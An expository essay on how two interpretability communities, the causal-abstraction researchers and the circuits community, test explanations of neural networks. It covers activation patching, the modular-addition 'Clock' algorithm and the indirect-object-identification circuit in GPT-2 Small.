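# How causal-abstraction researchers and the circuits community test explanations of neural networks

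## Two communities that interpret neural networks

Interpretability is the study of why neural networks give the outputs they do. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but not the computation the trained network carries out. Training produces millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and to find out what they do, researchers have to examine the network, guess, and experiment.

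Two groups have shaped how researchers run those experiments on language models. Causal-abstraction researchers, a mainly academic group around Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts, write an explanation as a small causal model, then test whether the network behaves as that model predicts. The circuits community grew out of Chris Olah's work at OpenAI and Anthropic and out of the AI safety movement, whose members worry about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In their guides, members of the circuits community advise newcomers to explore first and formalise later, if at all. Members of both groups often perform the same operation on a network, but they differ in what they do before and after it.

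### Layers, heads and activations

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind modern language models. Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, explains transformers using GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards.

The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve successive layers then update these vectors. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a block of 3,072 neurons, which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and blocks add their output to the vector at each position, so a layer can use what any earlier layer added. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at each position into scores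 for the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes, such as one neuron's value, one head's output, or the running vector at some position after layer 6. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input.

### Causal models, interventions and patching

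A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) uses a very small one for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single noun. For example, if some children are not holding plants, it follows that they are not holding flowers. Without "not", the inference is reversed, so if they are holding flowers, it follows that they are holding plants. An algorithm of a few lines solves the task by finding the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if "not" is present.

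Intervening on a causal model means setting one variable by hand and letting the usual rules compute the rest. If a researcher sets the noun relation to its opposite and leaves the "not" alone, the verdict flips. Observing which values tend to occur together would not establish this effect, for the same reason that doctors run drug trials instead of comparing people who happen to take a drug with people who don't. Researchers can intervene on a network in the same way by running it as far as some activation, overwriting that activation, and letting the run continue.

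Activation patching is an intervention in which the new value comes from another run of the same network. In an example from Nanda's guide, the model should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence and replaces one activation with its counterpart from the first run. This could be the running vector at the end of the landmark's name after layer 6. The later layers compute as usual, and the researcher measures how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", commonly using the difference between the two words' scores. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where it affects the output.

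The choice of the second sentence largely determines what the swap tests. Both sentences are prompts for a fact, both have a place as the answer, and both name a famous landmark, so the swap changes none of these. If the answer changes to Paris, the activation must have carried something that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, but the swap doesn't show exactly what.

### Separate beginnings

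*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the fullest account of how the groups arose. It is not quite neutral, because it appeared at BlackboxNLP, the academic side's home workshop, though Saphra and Wiegreffe discussed it with both Olah and Nanda.

By 2016, researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) were publishing focused studies of what networks learn about language, at first on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. A popular tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's syntactic category, from the network's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of this work to between 2016 and 2019 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The first BlackboxNLP workshop took place in November 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences,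 gave interpretability its own track.

Criticism of probing followed almost as quickly. Without proper baselines, many probes appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. Even a good probe shows only that an activation contains information, not whether the network uses it. Some researchers at the 2018 workshop had already gone further by intervening on the network, two years before anyone spoke of mechanistic interpretability. Giulianelli and colleagues, whose work Geiger and colleagues cite as a precedent, used their probes to adjust a recurrent network's activations mid-sentence to preserve information about whether the subject was singular or plural. This improved the network's verb agreement.

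In 2020, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision, and a series of papers had raised doubts about them. Olah's team at OpenAI instead wanted to explain neurons by the weights that connect them, and to find small groups of connected neurons, which they named circuits, that compute something a person can understand. They published their first post in March 2020 in Distill, an online journal. Olah has since confirmed that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps.

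As Saphra and Wiegreffe say, the programme was new within vision. Its core members then moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they switched from images to language models, which a community with similar aims was already studying. They described their goal as reverse engineering, like a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Some of their findings were new. NLP researchers had already catalogued what individual attention heads do, but the Anthropic group's 2022 work on induction heads explained how heads in different layers combine to continue a repeated pattern, so that a model that has read "ABABA" predicts "B".

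On this account, the newcomers differed more in culture than in method. Many came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them would help reduce the risk. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, has been a main way into the community since 2021. Until mid-2023, most results appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invite-only workshops. Some members argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers followed conference proceedings, so they did not know that a second community was growing.

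### The quarrel over prior work

They found out when the circuits community started publishing at academic conferences, around 2023. Complaints followed, mostly on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one new paper ignored about five years of directly relevant work, including better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also records mechanistic researchers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into what models do than the older methods had.

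Activation patching is a good test of the complaint because the dates are easy to check. Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic and then, according to his introduction on the podcast AXRP (2023), turned to independent research and to producing resources for the field. His guide therefore reached many beginners, and in it he credits patching to the "ROME paper", Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They corrupted a sentence by adding noise to the vectors of its subject, restored individual activations from the clean run to see which ones recovered the right answer, and then edited the model's weights at the locations this identified. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name.

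In a footnote, Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the technique to two papers from 2020. One is Vig, Gehrmann, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. It takes over a method from causal inference in which a neuron or attention head plays the part of a go-between, and the researcher measures how much of the input's effect on the output passes through it. The authors applied this to gender bias in language models. (So the Belinkov who complained in 2023 had a stake in the matter.)

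Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested whether BERT, a Google transformer that they had trained further on their task, implemented the small algorithm. They considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation between the two nouns, picked the most promising, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. Then they looked for sets of examples on which BERT's answer changed exactly when the algorithm's answer would. The largest set they found contained 98 of the 2,678 examples. That is far more than chance would produce but far less than the whole dataset, so the word "partially" in the paper's title is accurate.

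"Parallel invention" describes this only loosely. The two 2020 papers were not independent, since Geiger and colleagues cite Vig's interventions and describe the findings. The purposes also differed. Vig's group asked which components matter, a question that circuits researchers routinely use patching to answer. Geiger's group already had an algorithm and asked whether the network ran it. Meng's group wanted to know where to edit. But the NLP researchers were right on the narrow point of credit, and the mistake mattered because a reader who trusted the guide would have dated the history from 2022 and missed the version of patching that tests a stated hypothesis.

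### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024 people were using the word "mechanistic" so freely that it no longer settled who was doing what. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four senses:

- Narrow technical: research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, which explain all or part of the way from input to output.
- Broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, whether or not it makes a causal claim.
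- Narrow cultural: any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever the method.
- Broad cultural: all interpretability research, especially on language models.

These senses can classify the same paper very differently. Vig's study of gender bias is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense but not in the narrow cultural one. A study by a MATS graduate that only trains probes is mechanistic only in the narrow cultural sense. Nanda's guide counts activation patching as mechanistic and credits the ROME paper with the technique but, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observe, puts that paper outside the field. Nanda called the boundary fuzzy and wrote that the field mostly "feels distinct" to him in its culture, its taste in research and the evidence its members care about.

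Geiger and some other researchers on the causal side have argued for a sense stricter than any of the four, in which an explanation must cover the complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe think induction heads fail this standard because one would still have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B". Yet Nanda's guide lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit. The two sides can therefore accept the same experiments on induction heads and still disagree about whether the explanation is complete.

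### Where the division is too simple

Causal-abstraction researchers are only one part of the NLP community. Many of their colleagues work with probes, attention maps or linguistic theory and never write down a causal model. The circuits community is varied too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still ties mechanistic interpretability closely to Anthropic and the AI safety movement, but notes that academic labs increasingly pursue it. The paper also describes a split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases.

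Some researchers also work across the two communities. Geiger and Nanda both helped organise a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024. Geiger also co-wrote the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research. Saphra, who wrote the history of the split, co-wrote a paper with Barez and colleagues that describes the once scattered communities as converging under Olah's term.

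Academic work is not always formal, either. In 2020 Geiger, Richardson and Potts tried random swaps at all 36 candidate locations in BERT before choosing one, and found their sets of examples with a greedy search. They described their method as "not yet formally grounded", and the theory came later. Outside academia, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, a demanding formal test of explanations. Nanda's guide is informal, but in it he ranks patching below a full reverse engineering of the weights, which he calls the gold standard of evidence. He prefers patching on large models because it scales.

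### When is an explanation correct?

Suppose that in the landmark example, patching in one activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. One researcher concludes that the activation holds the fact "is in Paris". Another thinks it holds only the landmark's identity, and that later layers look up the city. Both explanations predict the same result, so this experiment can't distinguish between them.

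A new experiment might show whether the activation holds the landmark's identity or only its city. Researchers could put the same activation into a sentence about what the Colosseum is made of. The model should then lean towards "iron" if the activation holds the identity, but not if it holds only the city. A third explanation could still fit the results of both experiments, for instance that the activation holds the identity and the city together. Nanda concedes more generally that interventions are much better at showing how the parts of a network fit together than what each part represents.

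Ayonrinde and Jaburi, writing from the AI safety side, define mechanistic interpretability as the practice of giving causal explanations that could turn out to be false. They hold that how well such an explanation fits a model is well defined. Even if they are right, researchers still have to decide which swaps to try, on which inputs, and how close the match must be before they call an explanation of a network correct. The two groups differ on these choices.

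## Starting from a hypothesis or from exploration

Causal-abstraction researchers choose an algorithm before they examine the network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned the approach of the 2020 BERT study into a general method: state a causal model, search the network for places that could hold its variables, and test those places with swaps. They suggest taking candidate models from linguistics and cognitive science.

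Causal-abstraction researchers use a network that adds three numbers as a teaching example. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the hypothesis is that the network also stores the sum of the first two somewhere. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the values thought to hold that sum with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right and the researcher has found where the sum is stored, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

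The group then turned to a harder, real case, a dataset of sentence pairs full of quantifiers, negations and modifiers. Geiger had earlier generated it with an algorithm from natural logic, which reasons directly over the structure of ordinary sentences. The group therefore already knew one procedure that solved the task, and used simplified versions of it as hypotheses. A network based on BERT got 88% of the pairs right, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got 46%. The group found parts of the algorithm in the BERT-based network but none in the LSTM. The LSTM result is reassuring because a method that found the algorithm in every network couldn't show which networks use it.

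As in 2020, the researchers explore many places in the network, but they only look for the algorithms they brought with them.

### Nanda's advice to explore first

Neel Nanda tells newcomers to start by exploring. "You don't need a plan," he writes, and it is fine to be confused. The aim is to learn as much as possible per unit of time. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes, or faster, unless the experiments take too long to run. Anyone who has learned nothing in two hours should change approach, he says, and after two or three dead ends it's fine to pick another problem. He wrote this for people doing practice projects of one to five days, but adds that in his experience researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what the plan should be.

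In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda explains that researchers often don't know at the start which questions are worth asking. They might begin by wondering what changes in a language model during chat fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They only later arrive at a claim that an experiment could refute, for example that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the token marking the end of the user's turn. Much of the work is discovering that "where is this stored?" is a good question, and the hypothesis is often easy to write down after that. Nanda thinks junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis.

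Whether to start from a hypothesis or from exploration depends on the problem. Geiger and colleagues had a network trained on one task and knew an algorithm that solves that task. Someone studying what fine-tuning does to a chat model has neither, so to start from a hypothesis they would have to invent an algorithm more or less from scratch.

### Olah's comparison with natural science

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for observation on more general grounds. They thought interpretability closely fit Thomas Kuhn's description of fields that have not yet agreed on what they study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted to judge results with benchmarks and others with user studies. Olah and colleagues proposed using the standards of natural science instead. Researchers would study a network empirically, much as they would an organism,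 and make falsifiable claims about it.

Olah and colleagues compare their work with early microscopy to answer people who find interpretability too qualitative to be scientific. By their account, microscopes languished for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result.

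The circuits community's best example of exploration comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its neurons respond to curves, as one might have guessed. Others respond when a patch has fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help the network find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The team had not anticipated these "high-low frequency detectors" and was at first confused by them. A researcher who had listed hypotheses in advance would probably have included curve detectors but missed these.

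Olah and colleagues wanted theory as well as observation. They opened with three deliberately speculative claims about all neural networks, and pointed out that Theodor Schwann had done the same for cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong. To test their understanding of the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues set the weights of a replacement by hand and found that it largely mimicked the original. They also held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They agreed with Geiger that claims should be falsifiable, but disagreed on where to get them. They acknowledged that statements about a small circuit cover far less than statements about the behaviour of the whole model.

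### The modular-addition network

The best-known example of exploring first is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes a tiny transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and a sum that reaches 113 starts again from 0, like hours on a clock. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until, after around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

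Most people would do the task by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary. The network uses rotations. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Its attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

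sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network now has the angle of the sum. Because angles repeat after a full turn, it doesn't need to subtract 113. It then scores each possible answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

A single frequency would work badly, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. This network adds up the results from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

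In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda said he had not expected the network to do addition like this. The clue was the regular rise and fall of its activations as the inputs increase. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, showed that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible weight in the vectors for the input numbers. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of those.

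A researcher who started from arithmetic might not have found this algorithm. One obvious hypothesis is that the network computes the ordinary sum, then subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. To do that, it would have to distinguish a sum of 5 from a sum of 118. The rotations give the same angle for both, so swaps designed to find the ordinary sum should fail, and the failure would not point towards trigonometry. A vaguer hypothesis, that the neurons hold the sum modulo 113, would pass almost automatically because the output depends almost entirely on those neurons. But it leaves out how the network gets the sum, which is the interesting part. A researcher who started from a hypothesis could have tested the trigonometric algorithm, but only after someone had thought of it.

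### Fitting a story afterwards

The argument for stating a hypothesis first is that a network has so many activations that anyone who plots enough of them will find patterns. A pattern can't test an explanation that the researcher made up to fit it.

A pattern can even be real and still have no effect on a network's output. Geiger and colleagues constructed a small network that adds three numbers and has three internal values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number. The output is a copy of the sum of all three, and the other two values have no effect on it. Someone exploring this network would find the partial sum and might well conclude that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

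Nanda and colleagues call their style of interpretability "post-hoc", and they did read the five frequencies off the network they were explaining. But their explanation is precise enough to be proved wrong, and it passed tests that a story invented to fit a few plots probably would not have. They claim that all 1.4 million scores (one for each pair of inputs and each possible answer) should be combinations of five known cosine patterns. With five fitted coefficients, these patterns account for 95% of the variation in the scores. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

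They could then use the algorithm to study training, which it had not been fitted to. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. Both measures changed smoothly before the sudden jump in accuracy. This suggests that the network learned the rotations gradually, and that the jump came later, as training removed what it had memorised.

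The worry about fitting applies more strongly to general claims. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on the rotation algorithm to study how networks learn other mathematical operations, including permutations, which rearrange a list. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that even for modular addition, other training settings can produce a variant of the original algorithm. The original, nicknamed "Clock", adds the angles of two points on a circle, while the variant, "Pizza", averages the points. Some networks contain both. Careful inspection of one network therefore explained that network well but was a poor guide to what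 others do.

McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract algorithm that covers Clock, Pizza and the rest. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the same way, they argue, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and the network finds the right one by combining groups. They stated this as a testable hypothesis and predicted that the number of frequencies needed by networks with trainable input vectors, or more than one hidden layer, grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts they found across several kinds of network and many moduli fit the prediction well. Nanda recommends roughly this order, with exploration before the hypothesis, although here the two were separated by two years of disagreement and work by several research groups.

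Multiplication modulo a prime shows that inspection depends on guesses too. Networks learn this task as well, but when researchers applied the same Fourier transform, they found weight on all the frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the transform, which assumed the wrong structure. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If one orders the numbers by exponent and uses the Fourier transform for that ordering, a few frequencies again stand out, because the network turns multiplication into addition.

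Other researchers now start with the trigonometric algorithm as their hypothesis. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied Nanda's analysis to a different kind of network, one that generates images of the answers, and found that it uses the same trigonometric identities. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) predicted that a network whose design leaves less room for memorising without rotations would skip the long delay before generalising.

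### Hypotheses that leave room for surprise

Nanda thinks researchers can start from a hypothesis and still explore. When his interviewer on The Inside View pointed out that he had previously stressed being willing to be surprised and was now praising hypotheses, he said both were true. He argued that a hypothesis helps a researcher get started, and that someone with no idea what is going on will find it hard to notice what is surprising. He recommends having at least two hypotheses in mind and assuming that all of them are probably wrong.

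He described three ways he works. Sometimes he is fairly sure what is going on and runs experiments to confirm it. Sometimes the experiments go so well that he gets nervous and tries to break his own hypothesis, which he calls red-teaming. And sometimes he is confused, so he plots things and follows his curiosity to gain "surface area" on the problem. He credits this last mode with his biggest insights. This is one researcher's impression of his own career, so it doesn't show that exploration works better in general, but it explains why his advice to beginners favors exploration so heavily.

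Nanda's example of a useful expectation comes from a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. An earlier team had found that its activations contain the state of the board, but simple probes failed and the team needed more complicated ones to read off which squares were black and which were white. This seemed odd to Nanda, who expected networks to store such information in a simple form. He found that the network does store it simply, but as "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is. This is more useful because the network predicts moves for both sides. Without his expectation, Nanda might have accepted the earlier result and not looked further.

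### Using linguistics to limit the hypotheses

In their 2025 position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris call for more discipline at the start. They worry about alignment maps, the claimed correspondences between a causal model's variables and parts of the network. Stating an algorithm first doesn't help much if the researcher can then search through unlimited ways of matching it to the network. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions.

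As a remedy, they propose admitting only maps that fit known linguistic rules, and treating those rules as hypotheses about what happens inside the network. They also want researchers to test whether the proposed feature is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and to measure how localised the feature is.

One of their examples is nasal assimilation, in which an "n" before a "g" turns into the sound at the end of "sing". The made-up form "sen" plus "ge" becomes "seŋge", while "sen" plus "de" stays "sende". If a network has an internal feature for this rule, switching it off should give "senge", and forcing it on should give "seŋde", a form the rule would never produce. This is a good prediction because a network that had only memorised common forms would not be expected to make that mistake. They also discuss vowel harmony in Turkish, where a suffix's vowel adapts to the word it is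 attached to. In their example, the output stays "kitapta" however the feature is changed, so a researcher would have to look for the predicted change in the network's internal state.

These are proposals for experiments, and we don't yet know how well they will work. The arithmetic cases give some support to the general idea, since the mathematics of multiplication suggested the transform that made the network readable. But that mathematics was a theory of the task, only loosely related to how people multiply. Linguistic rules describe regularities in human language, and a network could produce the same regularities in another way, as the Othello network did with its board.

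Studying networks can also inform linguistics. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) examined sentences like "What did she buy?", in which "what" comes first but belongs after "buy". They concluded that looking inside language models can advance linguistic theory. Researchers would be less likely to make that kind of discovery if they only considered maps that fit existing theory.

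## Finding a circuit by patching activations

Circuits researchers can begin without a theory of how a model works, but they need a behaviour narrow enough to measure. In their most studied example, a language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and searched GPT-2 Small for the parts that perform it.

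The task is convenient because the answer is a single token and researchers can generate as many examples as they like by putting new names, places and objects into a few templates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses it for much the same reasons. A simple procedure also solves it: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Like Geiger's group, Wang and colleagues therefore had a candidate algorithm from the start, but they used the results of each round of patching to decide which parts of the model to examine next.

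They were looking for a circuit made up of whole attention heads, which are coarser units than the single neurons, such as curve detectors, in Olah's circuits.

### Choosing the prompts

The researcher next pairs each clean prompt with a similar, corrupted one that has a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" turns the example into "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and changes the right answer to John. Both sentences have the same grammar and length, so a patch tests only the difference between them, as with the two landmarks.

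Small changes to the corrupted prompt affect what patching can find. In the pair above, the right answer changes from Mary to John and also moves from the first name in the sentence to the second. If the corrupted sentence starts with "When John and Mary" instead, the right answer is still John, but it comes first, as Mary did in the clean sentence. Patching then traces the recipient's identity but not the name's position. Using three unrelated names removes the right answer and exposes nearly everything the task depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list these and other corruptions, and recommend narrow changes for exploring and broad ones for confirming a finished circuit.

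### Scoring a patch

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The usual metric for the names task is the logit difference, which is Mary's logit minus John's. Each additional point multiplies the ratio of Mary's probability to John's by about 2.7. GPT-2 Small's average difference on the task is 3.56, which corresponds to Mary being about 35 times as likely as John. The subtraction also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both logits equally, such as a head that only makes the model more likely to predict a name.

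Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put this on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −3.0 on the corrupted one. A researcher copies one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the difference rises to 1.5. The score is (1.5 + 3.0) / 6.0 = 0.75, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the difference, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards John. The scores of different heads needn't add up to 1, because if one head passes its information to another, patching either one might restore most of the difference.

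The researcher then repeats this for every component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching them one at a time takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. *PatchLens* (2026) describes sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs as normal research practice. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest first patching the whole running vector at each layer and position, then individual heads or neurons.

An ordinary patch changes the input of every later component that reads from the patched one, so it doesn't show how the effect reached the output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out. It changes a head's output only where one chosen later component reads it, so researchers can tell whether the head affects the output directly or through another component.

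### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can copy clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, or corrupted activations into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first "denoising" and the second "noising". Denoising shows whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The two methods can identify different components, though people often treat them as mirror images.

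Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone doesn't recover "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any of them breaks the answer.

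If two heads each supply the answer and either one is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the other still works. Noising one head at a time therefore misses both, while denoising finds them. But a researcher who uses only denoising can miss most of the Nobel circuit.

### The heads Wang and colleagues found

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran GPT-2 Small on normal sentences, patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, and used path patching to see which heads directly affected the logit difference. Patching any of three heads near the end of the network lowered it sharply. At the last word of the prompt, these heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the recipient, Mary in the example. The researchers guessed that these heads, which they called "name mover heads", copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, they simulated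 each head attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues then used further path patching to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. They found four heads in earlier layers that influence the name movers' queries, which help determine where those heads attend. When they patched all four, the name movers paid more attention to John. These "S-inhibition heads" (S stands for subject) get their information from the second "John", where still earlier heads have detected that the name is a repeat. Some of those earlier heads are induction heads, which the Anthropic group had described as continuing patterns but which serve a different function here.

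Much of the information these earlier heads pass on is the position of the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The heads thus roughly signal that the model should ignore the name at a certain position. The three-step algorithm leaves out this detail, and a researcher who only checked whether the model drops repeated names could easily have missed it.

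Two findings complicated the account. Two heads consistently lower the right name's logit, perhaps because hedging reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues also found that disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. They picked the eight with the largest effect and called them "backup name mover heads". They guess that the model learned this backup behavior from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

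The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It doesn't explain the blocks of neurons. Disabling any one block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made GPT-2 Small fail at the task.

### How they checked the circuit

Researchers usually check a circuit by ablation, which means removing the contribution of some components. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of each component outside their circuit with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. These averages still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name. Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit against three criteria.

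- Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the whole model. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are missing from both. Random selections and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search for the worst selections found gaps of up to 3.09.
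- Minimality asks whether every head matters. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a setting in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original.

The completeness result is bad because a gap of 3.09 means that the model can do something without those heads that the circuit can't. The gap also happens to be 87% of 3.56, but here a higher percentage is worse. The worst selections usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

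Faithfulness is also easier to achieve than the 87% figure suggests. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit. Tests on random selections of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, though the worst-case search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The faithfulness score does not test the heads' labels, since swapping the names of the S-inhibition heads and the name movers would leave it unchanged. The evidence for what each head does comes from separate experiments on attention and copying.

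Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating John's name instead brought the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, but the result is still good evidence because the prediction concerned sentences unlike those they had used to find the heads.

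### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated parts of this work with different prompts and metrics. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched one head at a time, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. They recommend trying several corruptions.

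They also warn against adding random noise to the corrupted words, as Meng and colleagues had done to locate facts. Noise can disrupt more than the information the researcher wants to remove. In the names task, the name movers normally gave 58% of their attention to the recipient. After a name swap they attended to the other name, but after noise they split their attention, with 26% on the recipient and 21% on the subject. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

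This affects the earlier findings on facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise produced a clear peak in the middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping names. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers at once, and Zhang and Nanda found that this gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. The original peak looks much weaker under the method Zhang and Nanda consider better, though they don't claim it was an illusion.

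Zhang and Nanda advise against using plain probability as the metric because it can hide heads that hurt the right answer. In one of their corrupted runs, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Because of this limit, their search missed one of the two negative heads, but they found both when they used logit difference.

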